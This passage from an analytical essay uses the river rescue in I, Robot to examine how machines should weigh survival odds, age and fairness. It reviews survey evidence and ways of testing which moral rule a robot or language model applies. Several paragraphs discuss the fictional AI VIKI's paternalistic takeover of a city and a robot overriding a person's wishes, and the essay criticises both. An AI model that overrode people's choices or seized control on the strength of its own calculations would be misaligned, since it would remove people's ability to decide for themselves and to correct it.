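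VIKI also treats adults as children, saying, "You are so like children" (quoted in Grau). Grau thinks paternalism offends us largely because the people who practise it often don't have our best interests in mind, whereas VIKI apparently does. That seems to understate the objection. A patient whose doctor locked her in her house to stop her smoking would have a complaint even though the doctor was right about cigarettes. Spooner could make a similar complaint about the robot overriding his request at the river. This complaint has nothing to do with calculation, and it is probably the closest connection between the two episodes.

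VIKI says that the Three Laws are its only guide, but Mukerji can't see how they could justify sacrificing anyone. VIKI's conclusion would be plausible only if it also followed Asimov's "zeroth" law about humanity as a whole. If so, its mistake was to let the calculation override the ban on harming individuals. The NS-4 didn't override that ban when it compared two people's odds.

Viewers of the film can easily miss this difference, since Spooner distrusts robots because of the river rescue and the takeover then seems to prove him right. They may conclude that the calculation that let a girl drown led naturally to tyranny. But the better objection to VIKI doesn't apply to the NS-4, and if weighing one life against another is offensive in itself, so is triage. Grau similarly concludes that Spooner may have had bad reasons for rejecting utilitarian robots, even though good ones exist.

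Designers could act on the good reasons without forbidding calculation. They could prohibit a robot from injuring or confining people, and let it compare people's odds of survival when choosing among its remaining options. This robot would still pull Spooner out of the river, but it would refuse to help VIKI take over the city. The designers would have to decide how strict to make the prohibition, such as whether the robot could push a bystander aside to reach the water.

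## What do people want a machine to do?

Spooner's remark that a human being would have known 11% was enough is a prediction about people as well as a moral claim. If he is right, most people who knew both chances would send a rescuer to Sarah, or would at least disapprove of one who went to Spooner. In surveys, people favour the young, and in experiments they judge robots more harshly than humans for certain rescues. But participants rarely had to weigh a child's life against an adult's better odds, so the evidence on Spooner's prediction is indirect.

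### Sparing the young

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018. It showed people an autonomous car about to have a fatal accident and asked whom the car should kill. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories took part, according to VICE. Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) puts the number of dilemmas at nearly 40 million. People generally preferred to save the young over the old and larger groups over smaller ones, though there were some differences between cultures.

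In the Moral Machine, whoever the car hit was certain to die and whoever it spared was certain to live, so the survey shows only whom people would save when the odds are equal. The preference for the young therefore supports Spooner less than it seems to. A person who thinks a child's survival counts for slightly more than an adult's would spare the child in the survey, but would choose Sarah in the river only if they thought it counted for more than 4.09 times as much. Someone who counted life-years would value Sarah's survival at 1.56 times Spooner's, so they would spare the child in the Moral Machine and still pull Spooner out of the river.

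A large majority for the child would not settle this, because it would show how many people favour her, not how strongly they do. The survey also made people choose one group or the other, so anyone who thought a car should ignore age or toss a coin could not say so.

Surveys about scarce ventilators resemble the river case more closely, since a patient may die even with treatment. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers asked 525 people in the United Kingdom to list what doctors should and should not consider when there were too few ventilators. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* reports that the features people most often called relevant, without prompting, were age, general health, prospect of recovery, having dependants and the severity of symptoms. In a second survey, another 505 people judged thirty features one at a time as counting for a patient,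 against them or neither. That method cannot show what people would do when two features conflict, as age and prospect of recovery do in the river case.

### Raising and lowering people's risks

Psychologists have varied the odds more systematically in sacrificial dilemmas. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked 1,019 people about a man called Harry. In half of the scenarios, Harry can save two people from certain death, but only by raising the risk that a group of four bystanders will die. The risk always rises by 25 percentage points, so on average one more bystander dies. Each participant read one scenario and rated how confident they were that Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

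| Bystanders' risk of death before and after | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 1.55 |
| 25% to 50% | 1.19 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.89 |
| 75% to 100% | −0.55 |

People liked the plan less the closer it brought the bystanders to certain death, whereas someone who cared only about expected results would have given the same rating every time. In a second experiment, with 329 people, the final level of risk again made a large difference, but whether Harry had raised the risk by 25 points or by 50 made no significant difference. The same was true among people who correctly recalled both the starting and the final risk, so inattention does not explain the result.

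People seem to think differently about lowering a risk. In the other half of the first experiment, Harry kills one bystander to lower the risk to a group of eight by 25 points. People's ratings did not depend significantly on how high the risk was to begin with. Ryazanov and colleagues speculate that people believe everyone has a right not to be harmed but not a right to be helped. The pattern for harm also disappeared when the researchers replaced lives with investments.

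If this explanation is correct, the findings about harm have little bearing on the NS-4, which did not raise anyone's risk. But some people might not see the river that way. Suppose Spooner had a 20% chance of surviving if left. If the NS-4 went to him, Sarah would certainly drown. Going to her would give both of them some chance, but the expected number of survivors would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Someone who hated to leave anyone certain to die might accept that loss.

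#### Two groups, one rescue

One of the later experiments by Ryazanov and colleagues resembles the river case more than its sacrificial set-up suggests. Harry can help only one of two groups of eight people, and he will kill one bystander whichever group he helps. The killing therefore gives him no reason to prefer either group, and he is left to choose between two groups whose chances of survival would rise by different amounts.

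| | Chance if helped | Chance if left | Gain in chance | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 2 |
| Group B | 75% | 0% | 75 points | 6 |

The 84 people who compared the two plans had no significant preference on average, although an outcome-based rescuer would go to Group B. Each person had rated one of the plans beforehand, and those who rated the plan for Group B were more confident in it (1.87) than those who rated the plan for Group A (0.47). This advantage largely disappeared when they saw the plans side by side.

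One possible reason is that Group A has the higher chance of survival if helped. Some people may have looked only at that number, and others at how much help would improve each group's chance. The answers varied about as much as they would if they had been spread evenly over the whole scale, so they were not all near the middle. Both explanations are guesses, because people could not explain their answers in Harry's plans.

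In another version, Harry could cut one group's risk of death from 50% to zero or another's from 100% to 50%, so the gains were equal. Weak Pigou–Dalton for chances, the principle that equal help should go to whoever is more likely to die, would favour the second group if it applied to groups as well as individuals. People again had no significant preference on average. This is weak evidence that the principle is not a widespread intuition.

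People's judgments about harm also depend on whether they see plans separately or together. When people judged plans separately, they disliked raising four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 95% and mildly approved of raising it from 95% to 100%. This is sensible, since the first plan adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2. When they saw both plans together, they had no significant preference. They even preferred raising one group's risk from 0% to 85% over raising another's from 85% to 100%, although this would cause 2.8 more expected deaths. Ryazanov and colleagues take the side-by-side answers to be people's considered views, but admit that these are not clearly easier to defend than the separate ones.

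#### A threshold for breaking a rule

People judging sacrificial dilemmas give some weight to results. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments in which most people were confident that a man should not kill 99 people to save 100. They were about evenly split on whether he should kill one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. The ratio of people saved to people killed mattered more than the difference, since people gave almost the same answers about killing one to save two, ten to save twenty and a hundred to save two hundred.

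Nelkin and colleagues think this fits *threshold deontology*, the view that people have rights that others may override only when enough is at stake. When they added uncertainty, using a rocket that would save five people but might kill bystanders, answers depended on the ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost. It made no difference whether the rocket was likely to kill a few people or unlikely to kill many.

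A similar threshold could exist in rescues, where Lawlor expected people to give up the coin toss once two people's chances of survival differed enough. But we can infer little about that threshold from one for killing, since people may well need much less reason to depart from a coin toss than to kill someone.

### A sure rescue or a risky one

Yeo ran a cleaner test, with no killing, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*. Participants imagined captaining a ship in a storm and finding fifty people on an island. They could attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all fifty and a 10% chance of saving nobody, or save exactly 45 for certain, chosen by lottery. A second group chose between a 10% chance of saving all fifty and saving exactly five for certain. In each version, both options have the same expected number of survivors.

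Each islander's chance of survival is also the same under both options (90% in the first version), so neither a machine that counts survivors nor a believer in equal chances has a reason to choose one over the other. The captain's choice determines only whether the islanders all live or die together. Someone might prefer the sure rescue because it rules out the deaths of all fifty. Kamm has suggested that solidarity may instead require trying to save everyone together.

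Yeo recruited 400 people for this case and a similar one about poison gas, but about half failed an attention check, leaving 98 answers about the ship. People could say that the captain must take the risk, must choose the sure rescue or may do either. Requiring the sure rescue was the least popular answer, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Yeo found no evidence that the answers depended on whether the risky rescue had a 90% or a 10% chance of success.

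So the few people who answered did not insist on certainty, even when the risky rescue would probably save nobody. This gives Spooner a little support, since it suggests that many people will accept a low chance of success. But the islanders' rescue offered a much larger reward to make up for the low chance, while a rescuer who went to Sarah would save one person at most.

Yeo also tried a case with only one person in danger, a poisoned stranger who could have nine more years for certain or a 90% chance of ten. A preference for certainty seemed more common in this case, but the difference may not be real, because Yeo compared the results of separate statistical tests instead of testing the two cases against each other. If it is real, it is interesting because Rawls objected to treating many people's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person.

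Yeo's most useful contribution may be the question itself. Ryazanov and colleagues asked how confident people were that Harry *should* act. A person who answers in the middle of that scale may be unsure, or may be quite sure that either choice is acceptable. The distinction matters for Spooner's claim, because people who think the NS-4 was free to save either Sarah or Spooner do not agree with him.

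### When the chooser is in danger

Spooner's own life was at stake, so he was not an impartial observer. In the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), people programmed a car they imagined themselves in. Five pedestrians stepped into a tunnel, and the car could either hit them or swerve into the wall and endanger its driver.

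In the first experiment, 94 people faced risks of serious injury from 10% to 90%, with the driver's risk always equal to the pedestrians'. Swerving would cut the expected number of injuries by four-fifths at every level, so someone who counted everyone's injuries equally would always swerve. But people swerved less often as the risk rose. De Melo and colleagues also varied the two risks separately in a test with 276 people, who swerved more often when the pedestrians' risk was higher and less often when their own risk was higher.

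The third experiment measured how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before people would swerve. For each of five levels of risk to the driver, 111 people could choose always to swerve, never to swerve, or to swerve only if the pedestrians' risk was above a threshold they set with a slider. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but was always below it, so people were willing to take a larger risk themselves to spare five others a smaller one. An impartial driver who wanted only to minimise injuries would set an even lower threshold, at a fifth of their own risk, or 18% if their own risk was 90%.

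This method would suit the river case. A researcher could fix the man's chance of survival at 45%, tell participants that anyone the robot left would drown, and ask how high a child's chance would have to be before the robot should go to her instead. Anyone who answered 11% or less would agree with Spooner. Replacing the child with another adult would show how much age affected the answer. The researcher would also have to check that participants believed the figures. Nelkin and colleagues note that people who are told an outcome is certain often substitute their own estimate.

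Ryazanov, Yeo, de Melo and their respective colleagues did not run such a test with one person on each side. Sundvall and colleagues set one person against another in one of their experiments, but never varied the odds.

### Do people judge robots by another standard?

Spooner contrasts the robot with a human, so his complaint also depends on whether people expect the same of both. A series of experiments by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues suggests that they do not. In the first, from 2015, as Sundvall and colleagues summarise it, people blamed a human more for killing one person to save five than for letting the five die, but blamed a robot about equally for either choice. Asked which choice was wrong, people thought it worse for the robot to let the five die and worse for the human to kill the one.

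This may mean that people want robots to act, although it is sometimes taken to mean that they want utilitarian robots. In 2021, Komatsu and colleagues found that people in Japan and the United States judged a robot more harshly than a human specifically for failing to act. Also in 2021, Starr and colleagues found that people trusted a robot adviser more when it recommended sacrificing one person for several. That was also a recommendation to act, so these results may not carry over to the river case, where doing nothing was not an option.

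Sundvall and colleagues describe two other studies that bear on Spooner's shout. In 2019, Malle and colleagues asked people about an order to launch a missile strike that might kill bystanders. People blamed a human pilot more for disobeying the order than for obeying it. They blamed an artificial pilot equally for either choice, and less than the human for disobeying. People may therefore be fairly tolerant of machines that refuse orders, at least when refusing spares someone. But in 2022, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human one for medicating a patient by force. The NS-4 similarly acted against a man's wishes when it rescued him while he was demanding that it rescue someone else.

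### The robot lifeguard

In Sundvall and colleagues' dilemma, a human or robot lifeguard must save either a group of drunk motorboaters or one innocent fisherman. In the first experiment, with 216 Finnish speakers, people rated the robot's choice about one point higher on a seven-point approval scale when it saved the fisherman. For the human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.31 points, which could be chance. So people did not want the robot to save the greater number, and they cared more about the reason for the accident when a robot was choosing.

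About 19,000 people responded when the Finnish broadcaster Yle put the robot's dilemma on its website. When drunk motorboaters had caused the crash, people rated the acceptability of saving the fisherman 6.32 out of 7 and of saving the motorboaters 2.94. When a motor failure had caused it, the ratings were 5.10 for saving two people and 4.93 for saving one. That small difference fits Taurek's view, but the website always presented the drunk-motorboater version first, which may have affected the answers to the second. In a later experiment with 915 people, where either everyone in the scenario was drunk or nobody was, participants clearly preferred saving two.

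In that experiment, people also rated an android's decision to save one person instead of two about half a point lower than a human's. When the lifeguard saved the two, they rated android and human about the same. In another experiment, the fisherman was the drunk one, so saving him meant leaving two innocent people to drown, and people rated the android 0.69 points lower than the human. Across the experiments, people judged robots more harshly than humans mainly when the robots seemed to make the wrong choice.

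The experiments suggest that people will have less sympathy for a robot than for a human who makes a choice they dislike, but they don't show which choice people will dislike. People who saw the river case as being about a child would be harder on the NS-4 than on a man who had also saved Spooner. If they saw it as being about the odds, they would be harder on a robot that went to Sarah. When Sundvall and colleagues had the rescuer choose between a single motorboater and the fisherman, they found no significant difference in how people judged robots and humans. They suggest that this choice may have seemed obvious, since saving more people was no longer a reason to choose the guilty side. In the river case, saving the child conflicts with saving the person more likely to survive, so the double standard might return.

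The robot's appearance may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. In one experiment by Sundvall and colleagues, people judged a human-like android more harshly than a human for saving the guilty pair, but did not judge a simple flying drone more harshly. Malle and colleagues found in 2016 that people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human, but judged a mechanical-looking one differently. The NS-4 is humanoid, so people would judge it more harshly than a human if the first result applies, and about the same if the second does.

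### What people prefer and what is right

Even a clear majority for saving Sarah would not show that the NS-4 chose wrongly. Yeo treats people's judgments about cases as some evidence for a moral theory, which is how Mukerji uses the film. But such evidence is weaker when the judgments depend on something irrelevant. In the lifeguard experiment with one motorboater, Sundvall and colleagues changed one word to make him seem of high or low social status. Approval of leaving him to save the fisherman was 0.43 points higher when he seemed of high status. A company that trained its robots to match public opinion would teach them to be less willing to save a person who seemed wealthy.

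Opinions also depend on what people believe others think. In the last experiment by de Melo and colleagues, 200 people learned what earlier drivers had supposedly done. Those who heard swerving was common were more likely to swerve than those who heard it was rare. If a robot's makers announced that most people wanted children saved first, the announcement might increase support for doing so.

People can also want a machine to behave differently from how they think it should. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies of nearly 2,000 people by some of the Moral Machine researchers. Participants thought that a self-driving car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put the occupants first. A parent might similarly approve of rescue robots that prioritized the people most likely to survive, but still want the one at the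 local beach to save their own child.

Governments need not follow either preference. In 2017, the year before the Moral Machine results appeared, the German transport ministry adopted an ethics commission's recommendation that cars should not use age or gender to decide such dilemmas. A robot under the same rule could not favour Sarah because she was twelve, even if most people wanted it to. Scientific American suggests that many of the survey's respondents might agree with the experts if they had time to reflect. Researchers could test this by asking people to explain their choices and then choose again.

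## Can a rescue choice reveal which theory a machine applies?

We can't tell from a single rescue how a robot chose whom to save. The NS-4 went to Spooner, as we would expect from a robot that maximises expected survivors. A robot following a hospital's triage rule would also have gone to him, and one that preferred adults, went to the nearer car or held a lottery might have done so too.

The robot's rescue of Spooner rules out some theories. A robot that always put children first would have gone to Sarah, and so would one that took Spooner's shout as giving up his claim to be rescued. The rescue is only weak evidence for choosing among the remaining rules. A robot that maximises survivors was certain to choose Spooner, while one that tosses a coin had a 50% chance of doing so, so his rescue only doubles the odds that the robot was maximising survivors rather than tossing a coin. A weighted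 lottery would have sent the robot to him about 80% of the time, so the odds of maximising over that rule rise by a factor of only 1.24. If Spooner's car was the nearer one, his rescue doesn't help distinguish a robot that goes to the person more likely to survive from one that goes to whoever is closest.

Knowing that the robot calculated the percentages is only limited evidence of which theory it applied. A coin toss doesn't require them, but a weighted lottery does, and so does a rule that puts children first only if their chance of survival is above some minimum, such as 15%.

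### Rewriting a rule as a ranking of outcomes

Watching more rescues would help, but philosophers can *consequentialize* many rule-based theories, which means rewriting them as outcome-based theories that require exactly the same acts. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under a theory and "build them into the consequences". If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise becomes so bad that no amount of other good can make up for it.

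A "children first" rule can also be written as a ranking of outcomes. One designer could tell a robot to go to the child whenever there is one. Another could have it rank every outcome in which it tried to save the child above every outcome in which it left the child for an adult. The two robots would behave identically in every rescue. A large but finite bonus for children would lead to different choices when the odds are extreme. A robot that counted one child as worth a thousand adults would still leave a child with a 0.01% chance of survival for a man with a 45% chance, because 0.0001 × 1,000 is only 0.1, which is less than 0.45. Extreme odds can therefore expose a heavy weighting, but they can't distinguish an absolute rule from a ranking that gives children absolute priority.

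Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the same can be done with any plausible non-consequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* points out that the method also works in the other direction. Suppose Kantianism holds that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. Someone can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by adding that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises happiness. A robot that always saves the person more likely to survive could then be described as applying an unusual form of Kantianism.

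Dreier thinks a theory and its rewritten version are the same theory in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. His opponents say the two still give different explanations of why an act is right. In the encyclopedia's example, two people agree that we should always maximise happiness, one because that produces the best outcome and the other because God wills it. They would disagree if the second became convinced that God wills something else.

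In a machine, this difference would appear when someone changed its programming. If the company lowered the value assigned to a child's survival, a robot that calculates with that value might start leaving children behind, while a robot with a separate instruction to put children first would make the same choices as before. An engineer could see this by reading the code, but nobody could predict it from the rescues alone.

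### Rules that no ranking can reproduce

Brown replies that the recipe fails for some theories. He defines consequentialism broadly, as the view that there is exactly one ranking of outcomes from best to worst and that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. He then proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions, each of which suggests something to look for in a machine's choices. Brown leaves uncertainty aside for simplicity, so in the river case the ranking would have to cover each option's whole spread of possible results.

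One condition is that the same options must be right whoever is choosing. A rule that every robot should save its own owner violates this condition. If two owners are drowning and both their robots are on the bank, each robot ought to bring about the outcome that the other ought to avoid. Some philosophers respond by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes, but Brown thinks this abandons the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise.

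Another condition is that at least one option is always right. The strict reading of Asimov's First Law fails this condition because whichever person the robot does not rescue comes to harm.

Brown calls the remaining condition *dominance*. If one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one can't become right in a different choice where the right one is still available. A robot that settles for "good enough" can break this condition. Suppose it may attempt any rescue whose chance of success is at least 80% of the best available, and the chances are 45% for Ann, 40% for Bob and 55% for Cara. The minimum is then 44%, so the robot may go to Ann but not to Bob. If someone else rescues Cara, the minimum falls to 36%, and the robot may go to Bob even though it could still go to Ann.

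A rule that a careful designer might well write has a similar problem. Suppose a robot saves the person with the better chance of survival, unless the two people's chances are within ten percentage points of each other, in which case it saves the younger. A sixty-year-old has a 45% chance of survival, a forty-year-old 37% and a twelve-year-old 29%. The robot would save the forty-year-old over the sixty-year-old and the twelve-year-old over the forty-year-old. But it would save the sixty-year-old over the twelve-year-old, because their chances are 16 points apart. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking from best to worst can reproduce them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this kind of check to language models by having them compare pairs of wrongs and testing whether their answers form a consistent order.

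A machine's choices can show that it isn't following any single ranking of outcomes, but not that it is following one, because a rule may give the same answers. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore objects to textbooks that treat these two kinds of theory as mutually exclusive. If he is right, even a complete record of a machine's rescues might fit both.

### Five rules and five cases

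A few rules that somebody might build are easier to tell apart. In the table below, nobody survives without help. Everyone is an adult unless described as a girl, and nobody asks for anything except in the fourth case. A dash means the rule gives no answer by itself.

| Case | Most expected survivors | Best chance of saving anyone | Coin toss | Child first | Respect a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
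| Man 45%, girl 11% | Man | Man | Either | Girl | – |
| One person 20%, another 19.9% | 20% | 20% | Either | – | – |
| Girl 45%, man 11% | Girl | Girl | Either | Girl | – |
| One person 45%, who waives; another 11% | 45% | 45% | Either | – | 11% |
| One person 45%; five people 11% each, independently | Five | One | Either | – | – |

The first and third cases form a pair. A robot that saves the man and then, when the ages are swapped, the girl is probably following the odds. If it saves the man both times, it may favor adults, and if it saves the girl both times, it may favor children. It might also be responding to sex, so the tester should repeat the pair with a boy or a woman.

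Only the last case separates the two columns that follow the odds. Going to the five gives 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 expected survivors, compared with 0.45 for going to the one. But the chance that at least one of the five survives is 1 − 0.89⁵, or 44.2%, slightly below the one person's 45%. The gap is only 0.8 percentage points, so a small arithmetic error could change the answer. The gap is much wider if the five are on a single raft and will either all survive or all drown. The expected number of survivors is still 0.55, but the chance of saving anyone falls to 11%.

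The two rules can also disagree when only two people are in danger, if one of them might survive without help. In the earlier flood example, going to the woman gave more expected survivors than going to the man on the branch. But she has a 30% chance of surviving with help and he has a 40% chance without it, so if their fates are independent, going to her gives a 58% chance that somebody survives, compared with 60% for going to him.

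A real robot must act even in the cases marked with a dash, which its first rule doesn't cover, so its designers would add a second rule for them. A robot that puts children first and otherwise maximises survivors would differ from a pure maximiser only in the first row, and one that respects waivers and otherwise maximises survivors would differ only in the fourth. A tester who left out the relevant row would miss the difference.

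Varying the odds gives more information than adding rows. The threshold method that would suit surveys of the river case would also work on machines. It fixes the man's chance at 45% and varies the girl's. A robot that counts survivors would switch to the girl when her chance passed 45%, and one that counts life-years would switch at about 29%, on the earlier estimates. A robot that always puts children first would choose her even at 1%.

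The table also leaves out mixed views such as Lawlor's, which would probably favour a coin toss at 20% against 19.9% and the person more likely to survive at 45% against 11%. A tester might mistake this for inconsistency. Lawlor also defends Taurek against the bricks example by saying that Taurek was answering a question about one particular situation, and that changing the chances of survival raises a different question, which may need a different answer. If a machine treats each case as a separate question, its five answers might come from five separate rules. The tester could check this by using the first five answers to predict a sixth.

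### Detecting a lottery

One rescue cannot show whether a robot chose by tossing a coin. If the robot faces the same choice under the same conditions many times and goes to the man every time, a lottery becomes less likely with each run. A fair coin would favour him five times in a row only about 3% of the time. A weighted lottery is harder to exclude because it already favours him, and the probability of it choosing him every time falls below 5% only after fourteen runs. A single rescue of the girl is enough to show that the robot does not always go to the man, unless it made a mistake.

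Repeated questions can also be used to filter out inconsistent answers. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen language models a questionnaire about utilitarianism. They put each statement to a model in six wordings, ten times each, and reversed the order of the answer scale in some versions. When a model's answers varied too widely, they treated the average as uninformative, and they discarded five of their thirty measurements for this reason. This makes sense for a questionnaire, since a model that gives both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" as answers to the same statement has no clear position. In a rescue test, though, the same filter would exclude a model that chooses by coin toss, because its answers ought to vary.

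Variation in a model's answers doesn't prove that it is applying a lottery either. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects their choice of words. At a high temperature, a model may name the man in some runs and the girl in others even if it gives no weight to fairness, while at zero it may name the same person every time even if it would choose a coin toss when offered one. The tester therefore needs to include "choose at random" as an answer and then toss the coin. A model that consistently picks this option is endorsing a lottery, whereas one that switches between the man and the girl may just have no settled preference.

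Adding the random option may itself change the machine's choice. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in language models, warns that a third alternative can change people's preferences among the options in a dilemma, so it is safer to run the test both with and without the random option. If a machine goes to the man when there are two options and to the girl when there are three, either it is violating Brown's dominance condition or the extra wording has affected its choice.

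### Order and wording

A language model that always picks the first option will look like a perfect maximiser if the tester always lists the likelier survivor first. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time. They removed the bias only by combining the results of all 32 versions of the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether such a bias comes from an option's position or its label, such as "A". A tester should therefore swap the labels separately from the order, which makes four versions of even the simplest rescue. With a physical robot, the tester would instead swap the two people's places in the water.

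Consistent answers are still not enough to show which theory a machine applies. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options in morally ambiguous scenarios changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before additional training and 6.6% after. But the retrained model was slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem. It also sided with the narrator about as often as before, even when the researchers gave it both sides' versions. A rescue test could check for this bias by having the man describe the accident in one version and the girl's mother describe it in another.

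Wording is harder to control than order because there are many ways to describe a scene. One solution is to write a single story with gaps and change the contents of one gap at a time. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues built fifty such stories, each with eight versions, for *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024). In one, an architect called Noor can improve a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. The versions differ in whether the loss is a means to the improvement or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor acts or fails to stop a colleague.

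A rescue story that varies age, odds of survival, nearness and a waiver, with two options for each, would have sixteen versions, or thirty-two if each is told in both orders. If only the change in odds affects the choice, the tester has good evidence that the machine follows the odds. Small effects might be hard to see, though, because somebody in a rescue dilemma is always about to die. Fränken and colleagues used only mild harms when they compared people's judgments with those of language models, because earlier work had shown that severe harms can overshadow everything else.

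The tester should also change the names and the setting. A language model has very likely been trained on text about *I, Robot*, and if it recognises the scene, it may repeat what viewers have written about it.

### Helping impartially and being willing to harm

Even if a machine went to the likeliest survivor in every version, that would not show that it was utilitarian. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, point out that people commonly think it better to save more lives than fewer, other things being equal. In their account, utilitarians depart from ordinary morality in two more radical ways. The first is *impartial beneficence*, wanting to help everyone with no priority for themselves or the people they love. The second is *instrumental harm*, a willingness to harm innocent people when that produces a better result.

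Kahane and colleagues wrote a questionnaire of nine statements to measure these attitudes separately. One statement about impartial beneficence is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. One about instrumental harm is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Among 960 people recruited online, the two attitudes were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a second group of 282 people, the correlation was 0.14. Among 81 people who worked in or were studying moral philosophy, it was 0.75. The philosophers tended to accept or reject both parts of utilitarianism together, but most people's view of one part is a poor guide to their view of the other.

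The separation is not complete, since people in the group of 282 who scored higher on impartial beneficence also thought it somewhat less wrong to sacrifice one person for several. This link puzzled Kahane and colleagues because some of their earlier research had not found it.

If machines resemble the general public in this respect, a robot's behaviour at the river would be a poor guide to whether it would help VIKI take over the city. The tester would need to add a sacrificial dilemma. The river is also an easy test of impartiality, because both people are strangers and the robot gives up nothing by helping them. A better test would be a choice between the robot's owner, with an 11% chance of survival, and a stranger with 45%. Another would be a rescue likely to destroy the robot.

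Marraffini and colleagues gave this questionnaire to language models, and most endorsed impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. But a model's agreement may mean less than a person's, because two of the five statements about impartial beneficence concern giving up a leg or a kidney, which a language model doesn't have.

### Who sets the odds and the options

A story's author decides what the robot knows and what it can do. The NS-4 has two options, and nobody in the film asks whether it could have broken Sarah's window on its way to Spooner or called another robot. Human rescuers look for such alternatives first, and a machine's ability to find them may save more lives than its choice of moral theory. Researchers have begun to study this. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares people's choices in two-option dilemmas with their choices when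 the same dilemmas also offer a compromise and an alternative that reframes the problem.

The author also sets the odds of survival, usually for a purpose. Spooner's grudge has to be understandable without being obviously justified. If Sarah's chance had been 1%, few viewers would have shared his anger, and if it had been 44%, few would have found the robot's choice so logical. Writers choose such scenes because they divide people. In an ordinary rescue, though, the nearest person may also be the youngest and the most likely to survive, so most of the rules in the table would lead to the same choice.

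Outside fiction, a rescue choice depends on the machine's estimates as well as its values. A robot that went to Sarah might put children first, or it might aim for the most survivors and have estimated her chance of survival at 50%. A tester can rule out differences in estimates by stating the odds, but only if the machine uses them. With a physical robot, the tester would need a record of the odds the robot calculated.

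Finally, most tests of language models use questions about what someone should do. *Think Before You Lie* asks models whether they would recommend deception, which makes the experiment easier to control but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't capture what a model would do under stress. A robot could recommend saving the person more likely to survive and then fail to do it because its camera was wet or it kept switching between the two people as they drifted.

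## What happened when engineers wrote a rescue rule into a machine?

Since 2014, roboticists have built small robots that follow rules for keeping others out of danger, and philosophers and engineers have proposed similar rules for cars. A robot's engineers can read its rule in the code, so they don't have to guess it from its rescues as an observer would. Most of these rules fit in a few lines, but the rule alone often wasn't enough to predict whom the machine would save.

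### Heading someone off from a hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot, named A after Asimov, has to cross an arena about two metres wide without entering a square "hole" that exists only in software. A second robot, H, stands in for a person. H can avoid obstacles but cannot detect the hole, and it drives straight towards it. A can stop H only by driving into its path, so that H's obstacle avoidance turns it away.

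Twice a second, the software that controls A goes through these steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of each robot.
2. A simulator tries out about thirty moves that A could make next, and predicts what would happen to A and H over the following ten seconds.
3. The software scores the danger to each of them. In the paper's illustration, 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.
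4. A rule compares the scores. If H is equally safe whatever A does, A makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, A makes the move that leaves H least unsafe.
5. A sets off, and half a second later the cycle starts again.

The paper works through a simple case with four possible moves.

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
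| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Going right is the only move that makes the person any safer, so the robot, A, takes it and risks a collision. If nobody else were there, A would go left or stand still. In the real arena, A avoided the hole in every run when it was alone, and it saved H in every run when H was there too.

Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely matches Asimov's First Law. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* instead classes the robot as consequentialist, because it chooses by estimated consequences, and adds that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with deontological ethics. Both descriptions fit, since the robot judges actions only by their predicted results but gives the person's safety strict priority over its own.

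The rule doesn't account for odds, because the simulator predicts only one future for each move. In the river case, Spooner and Sarah each have less than a 50% chance of surviving even with the robot's help, so a simulator that predicted only the most likely result would show both of them dying whatever the robot did. They would then be "equally safe" under every move, and the robot would continue its errand.

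A designer could fix this by simulating each rescue many times and counting how often the person survives. The e-puck's simulator has time for about thirty runs per cycle, or fifteen for each person. With an 11% chance of survival, Sarah would die in all fifteen of her runs about one time in six, and the robot would then estimate her chance as zero.

### Two people in danger

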